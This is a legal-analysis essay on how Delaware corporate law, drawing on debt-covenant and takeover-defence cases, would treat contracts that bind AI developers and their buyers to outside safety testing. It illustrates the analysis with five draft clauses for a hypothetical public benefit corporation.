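| Fields and colleagues, before the RJR takeover | Poison put | 37 higher | Costs $3.7 million |
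| Fields and colleagues, after the RJR takeover | Poison put | 1 lower | Saves $100,000 |
| Fields and colleagues, after the RJR takeover | Coupon reset | 35 lower | Saves $3.5 million |
| Wang and Xia, 1990–2021 | Poison put | 11 lower | Saves $1.1 million |
| Wang and Xia, within a year of dropping a pill | Poison put | 33 higher | Costs $3.3 million |
| Griffith and Reisel, 1994–2014 | Dead-hand proxy put | 9 lower before adjustment, up to 50 lower after | Saves $900,000 to $5 million |

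Some of the disagreement comes from differences among the clauses. Poison puts vary in strength, and averaging strong and weak versions together can hide the value of the strong ones. Dead-hand proxy puts cover a different risk, that dissident shareholders will replace a majority of the board.

The companies also differ. Risky borrowers pay more to borrow and are more likely to have to offer protection, so a simple comparison can make the protection look expensive. Billett and colleagues give this explanation for the higher yields they report on bonds with change-of-control covenants. Researchers can adjust for credit ratings and debt levels, but not for everything a lender learns in private meetings with the borrower.

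I suspect each explanation is right about some companies. Wang and Xia found that borrowers paid less across all poison puts, as they would in an efficient bargain, but that companies that had just lost a pill paid more, which fits entrenchment better. The replacement explanation seems to hold for poison puts but not for dead-hand proxy puts, since Griffith and Reisel found no significant link between dead-hand puts and standard takeover defences. Healthways, which added its dead hand soon after shareholders voted to weaken another defence, may have been unusual.

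An AI developer should therefore be careful about when it signs a safety clause. A clause signed soon after investors made the board give up a poison pill would resemble the deals that had the worst results for shareholders, and a judge would have good reason to ask whether it was a replacement for the pill. The efficient-bargain explanation would be easier to believe if the developer signed well before any such dispute and got something measurable in return.

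### Pricing a duty that nobody trades

None of these methods can measure the main benefit of a safety duty. A bond's price shows roughly what investors expect to lose in a buyout, because they bear the loss. If a buyer drops an AI developer's safety tests, much of the harm may fall on people who own neither its shares nor its bonds. Its share price might even rise on the news, because investors would expect lower costs and earlier releases.

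Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, and that is also too few to study. Griffith and Reisel had hundreds of observations from borrowers with dead-hand puts and still got mixed results. A new model or a large contract could also easily move an AI company's share price on the day it announced a safety clause.

The estimate that covenants halve the chance of a buyout doesn't transfer well to AI safety commitments either. A poison put complicates a leveraged buyer's financing, but a testing duty would mostly affect what the buyer could do after the purchase, so its effect on the chance of a buyout would depend on the buyer's plans.

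A drafter can still estimate the cost by working out how much less a buyer should offer. Suppose a developer worth $250 billion releases three models a year, and the required tests cost $250 million per model, including lost sales from the delay. A buyer that would have skipped the tests faces an extra $750 million a year. If it discounts future costs at 10% a year and expects this one to continue indefinitely, it should offer $7.5 billion less, or 3% of the company's value. A buyer that would have run the same tests anyway has no reason to lower its offer.

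In a close auction, that difference could help the more careful buyer win. Deterring a harmless buyer is a side effect that a lender can fix with a waiver. The drafter of a safety clause should try to avoid it from the start, because a good buyer may be the developer's best source of money for safety work. An open-ended pause, or an outsider's right to reject the new owner, would worry even careful buyers because they couldn't calculate what it might cost them.

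## Which test a Delaware court would apply today

When Healthways settled in 2015, shareholders challenging a clause like its dead-hand put could rely on three overlapping tests, from *Schnell*, *Unocal* and *Blasius*. The Delaware Supreme Court has since merged them into one. A court would probably apply that test to a safety clause that made it harder to elect new directors. A clause that only required testing after a sale should face less strict review, though no court seems to have ruled on one.

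### A single test for interfering with votes

The merged test came from a dispute at UIP, a small private property services company in Washington. Steven Schwat, a founder, and Marion Coster, another founder's widow, each owned half the shares. In 2018 they deadlocked over the election of directors, and Coster asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian with broad powers to run UIP. The board, made up of Schwat and two executives, then sold a one-third stake to one of those executives, Peter Bonnell, for $41,289.67. The sale cut Coster's holding from half to a third, broke the deadlock and removed the grounds for a custodian.

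The Court of Chancery first upheld the sale as entirely fair, but the Supreme Court sent the case back, because a fair price doesn't excuse interference with a vote. When the case returned, Seitz (2023), in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc*, set out what a board must prove if it interferes with an election of directors or with a shareholder vote in a contest for control:

1. The board faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and acted for a proper reason. A belief that directors know better than shareholders doesn't count.
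2. Its response was reasonable, went no further than the threat required, and neither took away shareholders' votes nor coerced them.

UIP's board passed the test. One threat it relied on was that appointing a custodian would have let other parties terminate contracts on which UIP's business depended. A loose reading of the ruling might let a board sign a contract that penalizes a change of control and later cite the penalty as its reason for resisting one, as SandRidge's directors came close to doing.

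The facts of *Coster* don't support such a broad reading. Coster argued that Schwat and Bonnell themselves controlled the termination rights, but Bonnell testified that independent investors held them, and the evidence didn't show otherwise. The Court of Chancery also called the circumstances "exceptionally unique". Directors who had asked for the penalty would find it much harder to present it as an outside threat.

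It is less clear whether *Coster* covers a clause that a board signs years before any contest. A defender would argue that the board could not have interfered with a contest that didn't exist. A challenger would cite Strine's comment in *SandRidge* that enhanced scrutiny applies when a board signs a proxy put as well as when it uses one. The challenger would also cite *Healthways*, where the court let a claim proceed with no contest under way. The challenger has the better argument if the clause penalises the election of new directors.

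If only a sale triggers the clause, a court might still treat it as a takeover defence and apply ordinary *Unocal* review. The board would then have to show that the clause fell within a range of reasonable responses, which is easier than showing that it went no further than necessary.

### Valid but unenforceable

A court can strike down a term because of the board's reasons for adopting it, even if the term is within the company's powers. In March 2023, the board of AIM ImmunoTech, a drug company, tightened the nomination rules in the company's bylaws after the company had rejected two attempts by dissatisfied shareholders to nominate directors. The company then used the new rules to reject a third slate, led by the investor Ted Kellner. The Court of Chancery struck down four of the six main bylaws but let the rejection stand.

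Seitz (2024), in *Ted D. Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech Inc*, held that the lower court had confused whether a bylaw is valid with whether the board acted fairly. A bylaw is valid if it deals with a proper subject and is consistent with the law and the company's charter. To prove it invalid, a challenger must show that it could never operate lawfully. If the bylaw is valid, a court can still ask whether the board adopted or used it fairly, and the court applies the *Coster* test if the board acted during a proxy contest.

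The court held that one of the six AIM bylaws at issue, a single sentence of 1,099 words, was invalid because it was unintelligible. The other five were valid but unenforceable, because the board's main purpose was to block Kellner and keep control. The Court of Chancery had found two of those five reasonable. The court did not give Kellner another chance to nominate his candidates, because he and his nominees had given misleading answers.

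Seitz added that when directors act for a proper purpose, a court can remove the excessive terms and keep the rest. If their purpose was improper, the court can strike down the whole package. The drafter of a safety contract therefore shouldn't put a testing duty in the same package as a penalty for electing new directors, since evidence of an improper purpose behind the penalty could lead a court to strike down the testing duty too.

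*Kellner* concerned bylaws, and no outsider had given anything in exchange for them. An enforcer that had given the developer something in exchange for its promise could ask for an order like the one in *SandRidge*, which left the contract intact. That request would be less persuasive if the enforcer had known that the directors were protecting their seats.

### Moelis and the board's own powers

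The investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, and his affiliates the day before its shares began trading in 2014. Morris James' *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) explains that the board needed the founder's approval for eighteen categories of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, appointing senior officers, agreeing to a merger and renaming the company. Other terms helped the founder choose most of the directors even if he held less than half the votes.

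A pension fund sued in 2023. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster held that many of these terms violated section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which puts the board in charge of the company unless the statute or charter says otherwise. He wrote that "the Board is not really a board" when it needs so many approvals.

The *Moelis* court applied section 141(a) only to internal governance arrangements, not to outside commercial agreements, as Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* notes. A contract that gives an evaluator access to each new model looks commercial. A contract that lets a charity veto the budget and the choice of chief executive looks like governance, even if the parties call it a services agreement. A veto over releasing models is harder to classify. It would look more commercial if it depended on specific test results than if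 the charity could refuse for any reason.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling on January 20, 2026, because the fund had sued too late. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation of Stockholder Agreement*, put the delay at nine years. The usual limit is three years from when the claim arose, which was at signing. Delay doesn't bar a challenge to a void act, so the court also had to decide whether the terms were void. It held that they were only voidable, meaning effective until someone successfully challenges them, because Moelis could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter. The court did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a).

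Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, reads the decision as a broad change in the law, making a company's act voidable if the company could have reached much the same result by a lawful method, even one it never used. He infers that this holds even when the terms control the board's work in fine detail.

The time limit helps a safety enforcer, because a sale may come many years after the contract is signed. If a developer signed in January 2027, a shareholder who waited until after January 2030 to attack the contract's validity would probably be too late. But a shareholder could still challenge a later decision about how to use the contract. A new owner sued by the enforcer might also argue in its defence that the contract is invalid, and time limits often don't apply to defences.

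### Who can use section 122(18)

Delaware's legislature responded to the 2024 *Moelis* ruling before the appeal was over by adding section 122(18), which took effect on August 1, 2024. The Delaware General Assembly's *DE SB313* lets a company contract with current or prospective stockholders "in its or their capacity as such", notwithstanding section 141(a). The company can promise not to take certain actions, or to get someone's consent before taking them. A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful if included in the charter. The section excluded lawsuits already under way, so it did not apply to *Moelis*.

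The new section covers lenders, customers and charities only if they own shares, or plan to, and sign in that role. One reading is that the legislature protected only stockholders' agreements, which leaves an outsider's governance rights open to challenge under section 141(a). The opposing reading is that outsiders never needed the new section, because companies have a separate statutory power to make contracts and lenders have for generations restricted what boards can do.

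Each reading fits some contracts. An evaluator hired to test models has little need for section 122(18), but a charity with a veto over mergers would benefit from it.

A charity might try to qualify by buying one share, because the section sets no minimum holding. But a court could find that an evaluator with one share was still contracting as an evaluator rather than as a stockholder. Alternatively, a founder or large investor could sign the agreement and name the charity as the body whose consent the company needs. The founder and the company might later agree to drop that requirement, so the charity should have a right to refuse any amendment.

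Section 122(18) does not remove fiduciary review. The bill's official synopsis, reproduced by BillTrack50, presents the section as guidance on what companies may agree to and states that directors keep their duties when they decide whether to sign, perform or break such a contract. The section therefore helps answer the first question in *Kellner*, whether a term is valid, but not the second, whether the board acted fairly.

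The *Goosehead* settlement shows one way to reduce the risk. The founders of Goosehead, an insurance business, could veto mergers and other major decisions as long as they and the other original owners kept 10% of the shares. After a shareholder sued, the company added a "fiduciary out", which lets the board act without consent if it reasonably determines that its duties require this. The board must normally give the holders notice and a hearing first, and the holders can challenge its decision in court.

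A fiduciary out would make a safety contract easier to defend, but it would also give a buyer's directors a way to escape the contract. The drafter could limit the fiduciary out to terms that control the board's own decisions, such as a veto over a sale, and exclude the testing duty.

### When the developer is a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's business, to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. An informed and disinterested decision about that balance satisfies a director's duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. This test is about as deferential as the business judgment rule.

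Directors of an ordinary company can rely on safety as a reason only if it also serves shareholders. *Unocal* allowed directors to consider customers, employees and perhaps the wider community, but *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) required some related benefit to shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Craigslist's founders defended a poison pill as protecting the site's public-service culture. The Court of Chancery rescinded the pill because the founders had chosen a for-profit company and had to run it for its shareholders' benefit.

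The Delaware Court of Chancery considered harm to outsiders more directly in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). A Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the damage Meta did to other companies in its investors' portfolios. The court held that directors' duties concern the value of their own company. An ordinary AI developer could still defend safety tests by arguing that a serious accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, but it would struggle to defend a costly test that protected only outsiders.

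A public benefit corporation can make that second argument, provided that safety is part of its stated benefit or the tests protect people its conduct affects. Lawyers could still disagree about how closely a court should examine a defensive term:

- **The deferential reading.** Section 365 covers any decision that involves the balance. Signing a safety clause is such a decision, so a court should uphold it unless it is plainly unreasonable.
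- **The stricter reading.** Section 365 protects only disinterested directors. Directors who make themselves harder to replace have an interest in the result, so they must still pass *Coster* or *Unocal*.

The stricter reading is more convincing for a clause that affects directors' seats, because the deferential reading would let a board entrench itself just by citing the public benefit. The deferential reading fits a testing duty that does not affect elections, even if the duty makes the company less attractive to some buyers.

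Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would cost $30 billion, so the $2 million alternative makes a lawsuit practical. Private companies have no such alternative, so shareholders of one worth $500 billion would together need $10 billion of shares. Members of the public have no claim, even if the stated benefit is meant for them.

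A shareholder who claims that a safety clause entrenches the board is arguably not enforcing the balance, and so may not need the minimum stake. Suing to remove a safety clause could therefore be easier than suing a board for neglecting safety.

Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has been able to give up that status and become an ordinary company by a simple majority vote, unless its charter requires more. xAI, then a Nevada company, gave up its equivalent status in 2024. A safety contract shouldn't depend on this status, because a buyer with a majority of the votes could end it.

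### Private companies and controlling holders

*Coster* and *eBay* both involved private companies, so staying private doesn't avoid enhanced scrutiny. Whether the company has a controlling holder matters more. If one person can replace the directors at any time, a clause that this person supports does little to entrench the board. But if the board signs the clause to limit that person's votes, *Coster* applies in full.

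The controlling holder may also get a private benefit from the clause. Suppose a founder with 60% of the votes has the company sign a contract that makes a sale very expensive unless the buyer is another of the founder's companies. Minority shareholders could argue that this lets the founder buy the company cheaply, and ask the court to apply entire fairness, the strictest test.

The Delaware General Assembly's *DE SB21* (2025), which the governor signed on March 25, makes that test easier to avoid. It protects most transactions with a controlling holder if either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves them. A deal in which the controlling holder takes the company private needs both.

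The law treats anyone who can choose a majority of the directors as a controlling holder, which would seem to include OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust. Either may therefore want these approvals before the company grants it new powers by contract. The approvals wouldn't rule out a challenge under *Coster*, because the law leaves courts free to block devices meant to deter a takeover or a change of directors.

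### A charter term or a contract

Putting the safety term in the charter removes most doubts about section 141(a) and may also avoid enhanced scrutiny. In *Williams v. Geier* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court declined to apply *Unocal* to a charter amendment because shareholders, not just the board, had approved it. A term adopted before a public offering has a similar advantage, since investors can read it before they buy. A court could still review how directors later used any power the charter gave them.

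The drawback of putting the safety term in the charter is that a buyer can remove it. As Laster explains, a company can always amend its charter, and a merger can rewrite it. A buyer that owned all the shares could delete the term on the day the deal closed, whereas a company normally can't change a contract without the other party's consent.

The charter can give a special class of shares a veto over amendments and mergers, which offers almost as much protection as a contract. Someone independent of the buyer would have to hold those shares and refuse to sell them. Combining a charter term with a separate contract may work better. The charter could authorise the board to make a long-term safety commitment, and the contract could set out the duties. The charter term would make the contract harder to challenge, and deleting that term later wouldn't cancel promises the company had already made.

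### Nevada and Texas

A company's directors owe the duties set by the state where it is incorporated, rather than the state where it operates. *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate* (Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro, 2026) connects the *Moelis* appeal to the argument over companies leaving Delaware. Nevada and Texas, the main alternatives, give directors more protection than Delaware does.

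Nevada's statute applies the business judgment rule to most decisions to resist a takeover, and lets directors consider employees, customers and the community. The statute applies a test much like *Unocal* to action that impedes shareholders' right to elect or remove directors. A duty to test AI models after a sale would therefore be fairly safe from challenge there, while a dead-hand proxy put would need a reasonable justification. To hold a director personally liable, a shareholder must usually prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

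In May 2025, Texas wrote the business judgment rule into its statute for listed companies and for others that opt in. A shareholder must overcome a presumption that the directors acted properly and prove fraud, intentional misconduct or similarly serious wrongdoing. A company can also require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue on its behalf. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $45 billion.

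Both states would make it easier for directors to defend a safety clause and harder for shareholders to punish directors who abandoned one. The second effect is a serious drawback if enforcement depends partly on shareholder lawsuits. It matters less if an outside nonprofit can sue under the contract, because the parties can choose Delaware or New York law to govern it even if the company incorporates elsewhere.

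A developer can also reincorporate outside Delaware after it signs a safety contract. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, partly because the company wasn't trying to escape an existing or threatened lawsuit. A safety contract should therefore specify its own governing law and court.

### From the clause to the test

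A drafter can take these questions in order. More than one test may apply to the same clause.

1. **Is the developer a Delaware company?** If it is in Nevada or Texas, start with that state's statute. Expect closer review in Nevada if the clause impedes the election or removal of directors.
2. **Does the clause let someone outside the board control its decisions?** If so, check its validity. A charter term is safest, and section 122(18) can protect a stockholder's contract. An outsider's contract may face a challenge under section 141(a), usually within three years of signing. A valid clause must still pass the later questions.
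3. **Does it penalise a change of directors, or did the board sign it during a contest for control?** Expect the *Coster* test.
4. **Does a sale trigger it, or make it much stricter?** Prepare for ordinary *Unocal* review. The business judgment rule is possible if the duty has a clear safety purpose, costs a careful buyer little and predates any bidder.
5. **Does a controlling holder get a benefit that other shareholders don't?** Expect entire fairness, unless the company gets the approvals in the 2025 law.
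6. **Is the answer to questions 2 to 5 no?** A duty that applies equally under every owner and every board should get the business judgment rule, or section 365's similar protection at a public benefit corporation.

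## Testing five draft AI safety clauses

To see how a trigger, a consequence and an enforcer work together, suppose Bramley AI is a listed Delaware public benefit corporation worth $120 billion. Its charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. Shareholders elect all 11 directors every year, and nobody holds a controlling stake. Bramley has $4 billion of cash and owes $6 billion on notes that holders can sell back at 101% of face value after a takeover.

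In January 2027, with no bidder or rival candidates in sight, Bramley negotiates a contract with an independent foundation that tests AI models and owns no Bramley shares. The foundation will test Bramley's next 20 models for free. Commercial evaluators would charge $600 million for the same work. In return, the foundation wants one of the five clauses below. Bramley releases two models a year, and waiting for each test report costs it about $200 million in lost sales.

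Every result given here is an inference from rulings about debt, takeover defences and public benefit corporations.

### What Bramley's directors may weigh in a sale

The most recent of those rulings, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), is also one of the most helpful to Bramley. It concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower's debt covenants required it to hold $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was running short. Two funds that already held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its stock offered a rescue loan. In exchange, they could convert their old debt into shares at $2.25 each, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021.

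A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for a better offer and approved the deal in March. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and asked for a shareholder vote, but MPower never held one.

When an ordinary company sells control, the *Revlon* ruling usually requires its directors to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this duty doesn't apply to directors of a public benefit corporation, because the statute requires them to balance shareholders' returns against two other interests. He then dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit under section 365(b), which protects informed and disinterested decisions. The shareholders had challenged only the search for a better price. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a plaintiff has to allege that the directors failed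 to inform themselves about all three interests.

Bramley's directors could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer that would keep the tests. They should also get similar protection if they sign a contract that makes Bramley slightly less attractive to a careless buyer.

The ruling helps much less with a term about board elections. MPower's shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested, but Bramley's shareholders would be unlikely to concede that about directors who had made themselves harder to replace. Cook also left open whether a court might apply a modified form of enhanced scrutiny to the sale of a public benefit corporation and ask whether the directors had struck a reasonable balance.

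### Clause 1: the buyer keeps testing for 36 months

> For 36 months after a change of control, the buyer shall keep Bramley's outside safety testing in place.

A shareholder could challenge this clause before any sale, arguing that it deters bidders. A more likely lawsuit would come after a sale, if the buyer stopped the tests and the foundation asked a court to order the buyer to resume them.

Because a sale triggers the duty, the shareholder would ask for ordinary *Unocal* review, and Bramley would rely on section 365(b). The shareholder's best argument is that the clause looks like a takeover defence, because it stops a buyer from ending the tests but not Bramley's current directors. Bramley's best answer is that the clause costs a buyer little. A buyer that would have skipped the tests loses $400 million a year for three years, which at a 10% discount rate is worth about $1 billion today,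 or 0.8% of Bramley's value. A buyer that would have run the tests anyway loses nothing. A price difference of less than 1% would rarely stop a bid, so the clause should fall within the range of reasonable responses.

The clause would probably survive the shareholder's challenge under either test. The foundation might still lose its own case, because the clause puts the duty on a buyer that never signed it.

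The foundation would also have trouble claiming damages. The Legal 500's *Post-Crispo World* describes a ruling on Consolidated Edison's failed merger with another utility. The court held that the target company couldn't sue for the premium its shareholders had lost, because the loss wasn't the company's own. By the same reasoning, the foundation couldn't recover for harm to the public, and would need a court order instead. A better clause would therefore give the court something definite to order:

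> For 36 months after a change of control, Bramley shall give the foundation each new frontier model at least 30 days before release. Bramley shall not release the model until the foundation reports or the 30 days end, and shall not release it while a report shows a danger listed in Schedule A. The tests shall be at least as demanding as those in the year before the sale. Bramley shall not agree to a sale unless the buyer also signs this promise.

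RJR's indentures put a similar condition on asset sales. A hostile bidder that bought Bramley's shares from investors would not sign anything, but Bramley would still owe the duty.

### Clause 2: the buyer pays $2 billion for weakening safety

> A buyer that weakens Bramley's safety framework shall pay the foundation $2 billion.

Here the foundation would sue to collect, and the buyer would reply that the sum is a penalty. Contract law would probably settle the case before anyone reached the directors' duties. (This wording, too, binds only a buyer that has signed it.)

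The foundation could argue that nobody can reliably price the harm from weaker safety. It could also argue that $2 billion is 1.7% of Bramley's value, a slightly smaller share than the fee the Delaware Supreme Court upheld in *Brazen*. A buyer could also avoid the payment by leaving the framework unchanged.

The buyer has the better argument. The fee in *Brazen* would have gone to a merger partner that had lost its deal, whereas the foundation would lose very little if Bramley stopped asking for free tests. The payment is more than three times what all 20 tests would cost commercially. It is also the same whether the buyer disbands the whole safety team or drops one obsolete test. Strine's opinion in *SandRidge* would also help a shareholder who challenged the clause before a sale. He wrote that a contract that penalises a company, and therefore its potential acquirers, "has clear defensive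 value."

The probable result, again by inference, is that a court would refuse to award the $2 billion and would leave the foundation to prove its actual loss, which might be close to nothing. A redraft should ask for less money and more performance:

> If Bramley releases a model without a required test, it shall withdraw the model until the test is complete. It shall also pay an independent testing fund the certified cost of that test and of monitoring the model for 12 months.

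Suppose the test costs $30 million and the monitoring $50 million. A buyer that saved $200 million by releasing a model early would still be $120 million ahead after paying for both, so the payment alone wouldn't deter it. Having to withdraw the model would deter it, because the buyer would lose the sales it had hoped to gain. Customers could use the previous model in the meantime.

### Clause 3: an unapproved new board starts the duty

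> The testing duty begins when most of Bramley's directors are people whom the previous board did not approve.

Suppose a hedge fund nominates six candidates for the 11 seats on Bramley's board. A shareholder who supports them would probably sue during the campaign, as Kallick did at SandRidge, and ask the court to pressure the board to approve them. The *Coster* test would apply to the board's use of its approval power, and probably to its decision to sign the clause.

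The board could say that the burden on voters is light, because no debt falls due and the delays cost a third of 1% of Bramley's value each year. The shareholder would reply that the duty depends on who won the election rather than on what the winners do. If six directors chosen by the old board cancelled every test, the foundation would have no complaint.

Under *SandRidge*, the board could refuse approval only if it identified a specific and substantial risk. But at Bramley, no testing duty exists until the trigger is met, so candidates who intended to skip the tests would not be planning to break any promise. The board would probably have to approve them, and its approval would prevent the duty from ever starting.

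When a board approves new directors under a proxy put, the noteholders lose the right to early repayment, but the company still owes them interest and principal. The same approval would leave the foundation with nothing. This suggests that a court could leave clause 3 in place and it would still protect almost nobody.

The board-change trigger is better used for something modest:

> Within seven days after the sixth new director, however chosen, joins the board in any 24-month period, Bramley shall give the foundation the new directors' names and invite those directors to a briefing on this contract.

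Shareholders have no reason to fear a briefing, so it shouldn't affect how they vote. The testing duty itself belongs in a clause that doesn't depend on elections.

### Clause 4: only the foundation can waive it

> The testing duty begins once most of Bramley's directors are people who first joined the board through a proxy contest. Only the foundation may waive this clause.

This version fixes the weakness in clause 3 because the old board can no longer cancel the duty by approving the challengers. It also makes the clause equivalent to a dead-hand proxy put.

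A shareholder could sue the directors as soon as the clause became public, and could accuse the foundation of aiding their breach of duty. In the Healthways ruling, *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. John W. Ballantine, et al* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2014), Laster added that failing to waive the put for future directors might later support a separate claim. Bramley could therefore face one lawsuit over signing the clause and another during a proxy contest.

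The *Coster* test would apply because the clause is aimed so directly at elections. The foundation's best argument is that it has no loans to sell and no reason to protect Bramley's managers, and that a safeguard the board can switch off is worthless. The shareholder could answer that the foundation might waive the clause for candidates it liked and enforce it against the rest, which would give an organisation with no shares influence over who ran the company. Bramley could also have protected the public by requiring tests from every board, without interfering with elections. That makes it very hard to show that the clause went no further than necessary.

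Lamb's warning in *Amylin* creates two more problems. Free testing worth $600 million is valuable, but to meet his standard Bramley would have to show that the foundation wouldn't have provided it without the election trigger. Lamb also suggested in a footnote that a term this harmful to shareholders' votes would probably put the other side on notice that it might be unenforceable, so the foundation would struggle to claim it was unaware of that risk.

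Judging from Healthways, the shareholder's claim would survive a motion to dismiss, and Bramley would probably remove the clause in a settlement. If the case went to trial, the board would more likely lose than win.

If a court went further and found that Bramley had no power to make the promise, section 124 of Delaware's corporation statute (*Subchapter II. Powers*) could apply. It lets a court set aside a contract if that would be fair and all the parties to the contract are in the case. The court can award the other side compensation for its loss, but not for the profits it expected. The foundation might be paid for tests it had already run, but would not get the future tests it had bargained for.

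The redraft keeps the foundation's control over waivers but applies it to the tests:

> Only the foundation may excuse Bramley from a required test. This power does not depend on who Bramley's directors are or how they joined the board.

This wording only works alongside a testing duty that applies to every board.

### Clause 5: constant testing, and notice of a sale

> Bramley shall have every frontier model tested before release, whoever owns or runs the company. It shall give the foundation 30 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

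The foundation would sue over a missed test or a late notice. A shareholder who sued over the decision to sign would probably have to overcome section 365(b).

The strongest objection to a permanent duty is its cost. At the same 10% discount rate, delays that cost $400 million a year forever have a present cost of $4 billion, about four times that of clause 1. A later board might find the tests useless and still have to run them. A buyer could also argue, as some US courts have held, that either side may end a contract that has no end date by giving reasonable notice.

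The cost is also the best evidence of the directors' good faith. They accept the same delays that any buyer would face, and a board that wanted a takeover defence would be unlikely to choose one that cost its company $400 million a year. This draft seems the most likely of the five to survive a challenge, though that too is an inference.

The notice term needs more work. MPower received its lenders' first proposal on January 20, 2025, 11 days before its covenant deadline. If it had owed anyone 30 days' notice, its board would have had to break that promise or miss the deadline. A hostile offer creates a different problem, because a bidder that goes straight to shareholders doesn't need Bramley to agree to anything, so the notice would never fall due. The redraft deals with both, and adds an end date:

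> For ten years, Bramley shall have every frontier model tested before release, whoever owns or runs the company. It shall notify the foundation at least 30 days before agreeing to a change of control. If waiting would cause Bramley to run out of cash or breach a debt covenant, it shall instead notify the foundation within two days of receiving the proposal. It shall also notify the foundation within two days of learning of an offer made directly to shareholders.

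Ten years of delays would cost about $2.5 billion in today's money, or 2% of Bramley's value. The foundation would have to promise to keep these notices confidential and not trade on them, since news of a bid can move a share price sharply. The clause should also state what happens after a bad report, as the redraft of clause 1 does.

### Where the comparison with debt breaks down

If every noteholder used the put after a takeover, Bramley would owe them $6.06 billion, about $2 billion more than it has in cash. That kind of pressure can give lenders great power over a company. At MPower, a covenant that required only $17 million of cash led the board to accept a deal that could give two lenders nearly all of the company.

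A testing duty doesn't require a large payment on a single day, so Bramley's board couldn't warn voters about a forced refinancing, as SandRidge's board did. This is the best reason to expect a court to be more lenient with a safety clause than with a proxy put, but it doesn't apply to every safety clause. The $2 billion payment in clause 2 would take half of Bramley's cash, and failing to pay a large court judgment is a default under many indentures. An order to hold back an important model could also reduce revenue enough to breach a debt covenant.

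A safety duty can also be harder to escape. Morgan Stanley offered to refinance SandRidge's notes for a 1% fee, but new financing would not end a duty to test. A new owner that thought the tests were pointless would need the foundation's consent to stop them, however much money it had.

The foundation's interest is also harder for a court to measure than a lender's. The price of SandRidge's notes showed that their holders had little reason to use the put, but no market price shows whether a new board has made a dangerous accident more likely. The foundation would have to rely on its own judgment, and a court would have trouble telling a well-founded fear from a dislike of the new directors.

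On the other hand, Bramley's directors have a statutory duty to consider the people the foundation wants to protect. Those people can't sue if the directors neglect them, so a contract may be an outsider's only way to make the testing compulsory. This helps explain why a board would agree to a testing duty, but it does much less to justify giving the foundation a say in who sits on the board.

The directors may also benefit from a safety clause even if nobody designed it as a takeover defence. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that some practitioners call a public benefit corporation's duties a "sweet pill", because they let directors turn down a higher bid from a buyer that doesn't support the mission. A safety contract would give directors a stronger excuse to refuse. Bramley's directors could reject an unwelcome bidder for hesitating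 over the tests, but help a bidder they favoured negotiate a waiver.

Shareholder approval would not remove the suspicion. McCarter & English's *Business Judgment Protection May Not Be Available to Boards* describes the 2023 Edgio case. The Court of Chancery held that enhanced scrutiny still applies when a shareholder asks it to block a defensive measure, even if fully informed, disinterested shareholders have approved it. Bramley would also struggle to find disinterested directors to approve clause 3 or 4, since all 11 hold seats that those clauses protect. Approval from directors who had already announced their retirement would be more convincing.

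The benefit to sitting directors probably outweighs the other differences from debt when an election triggers the clause, because even a small penalty can sway a close vote. Directors gain much less from a duty that applies all the time, and the absence of a refinancing threat should count for more there.

### Before the board signs

Bramley's directors could lower the risk of a successful challenge by taking these steps.

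1. **Brief the board on the term itself.** Lamb put this job on the company's lawyers, and Strine wanted independent directors to police any term that could entrench managers. A one-page note could show what the clause would do after a friendly sale, a hostile bid and a lost election. For public benefit corporations, Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise recording in the minutes how the board considered each of the three interests. Cooley warns that minutes covering only the finances could leave the board exposed.

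2. **Record what the company got for it.** The file should include the foundation's first request, what Bramley refused, and what the foundation would have offered without the clause. Strine hoped companies would accept a proxy put only after hard negotiation and for a clear economic advantage. Cooley expects shareholders to demand a company's records before they sue, and Healthways had nothing helpful to produce when that happened. The foundation should ask for a copy of the board's resolution, since it could become a defendant too.

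3. **Sign well away from any contest, and publish the contract.** In *Coster*, Seitz remarked that the *Blasius* case would have looked different if the board had added its new seats "on a clear day". Bramley should wait if it has received a bid, a rival nomination or an angry public letter from a large shareholder, or has recently lost a shareholder vote on its defences. If a contest begins during the negotiations, it should sign only the duties that apply to every board.

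Publishing a clause helps protect it because challenges are subject to a three-year limit. In the Healthways hearing, Laster suggested that the three years might not start until the company disclosed the term, so keeping it secret could leave it open to challenge for longer.

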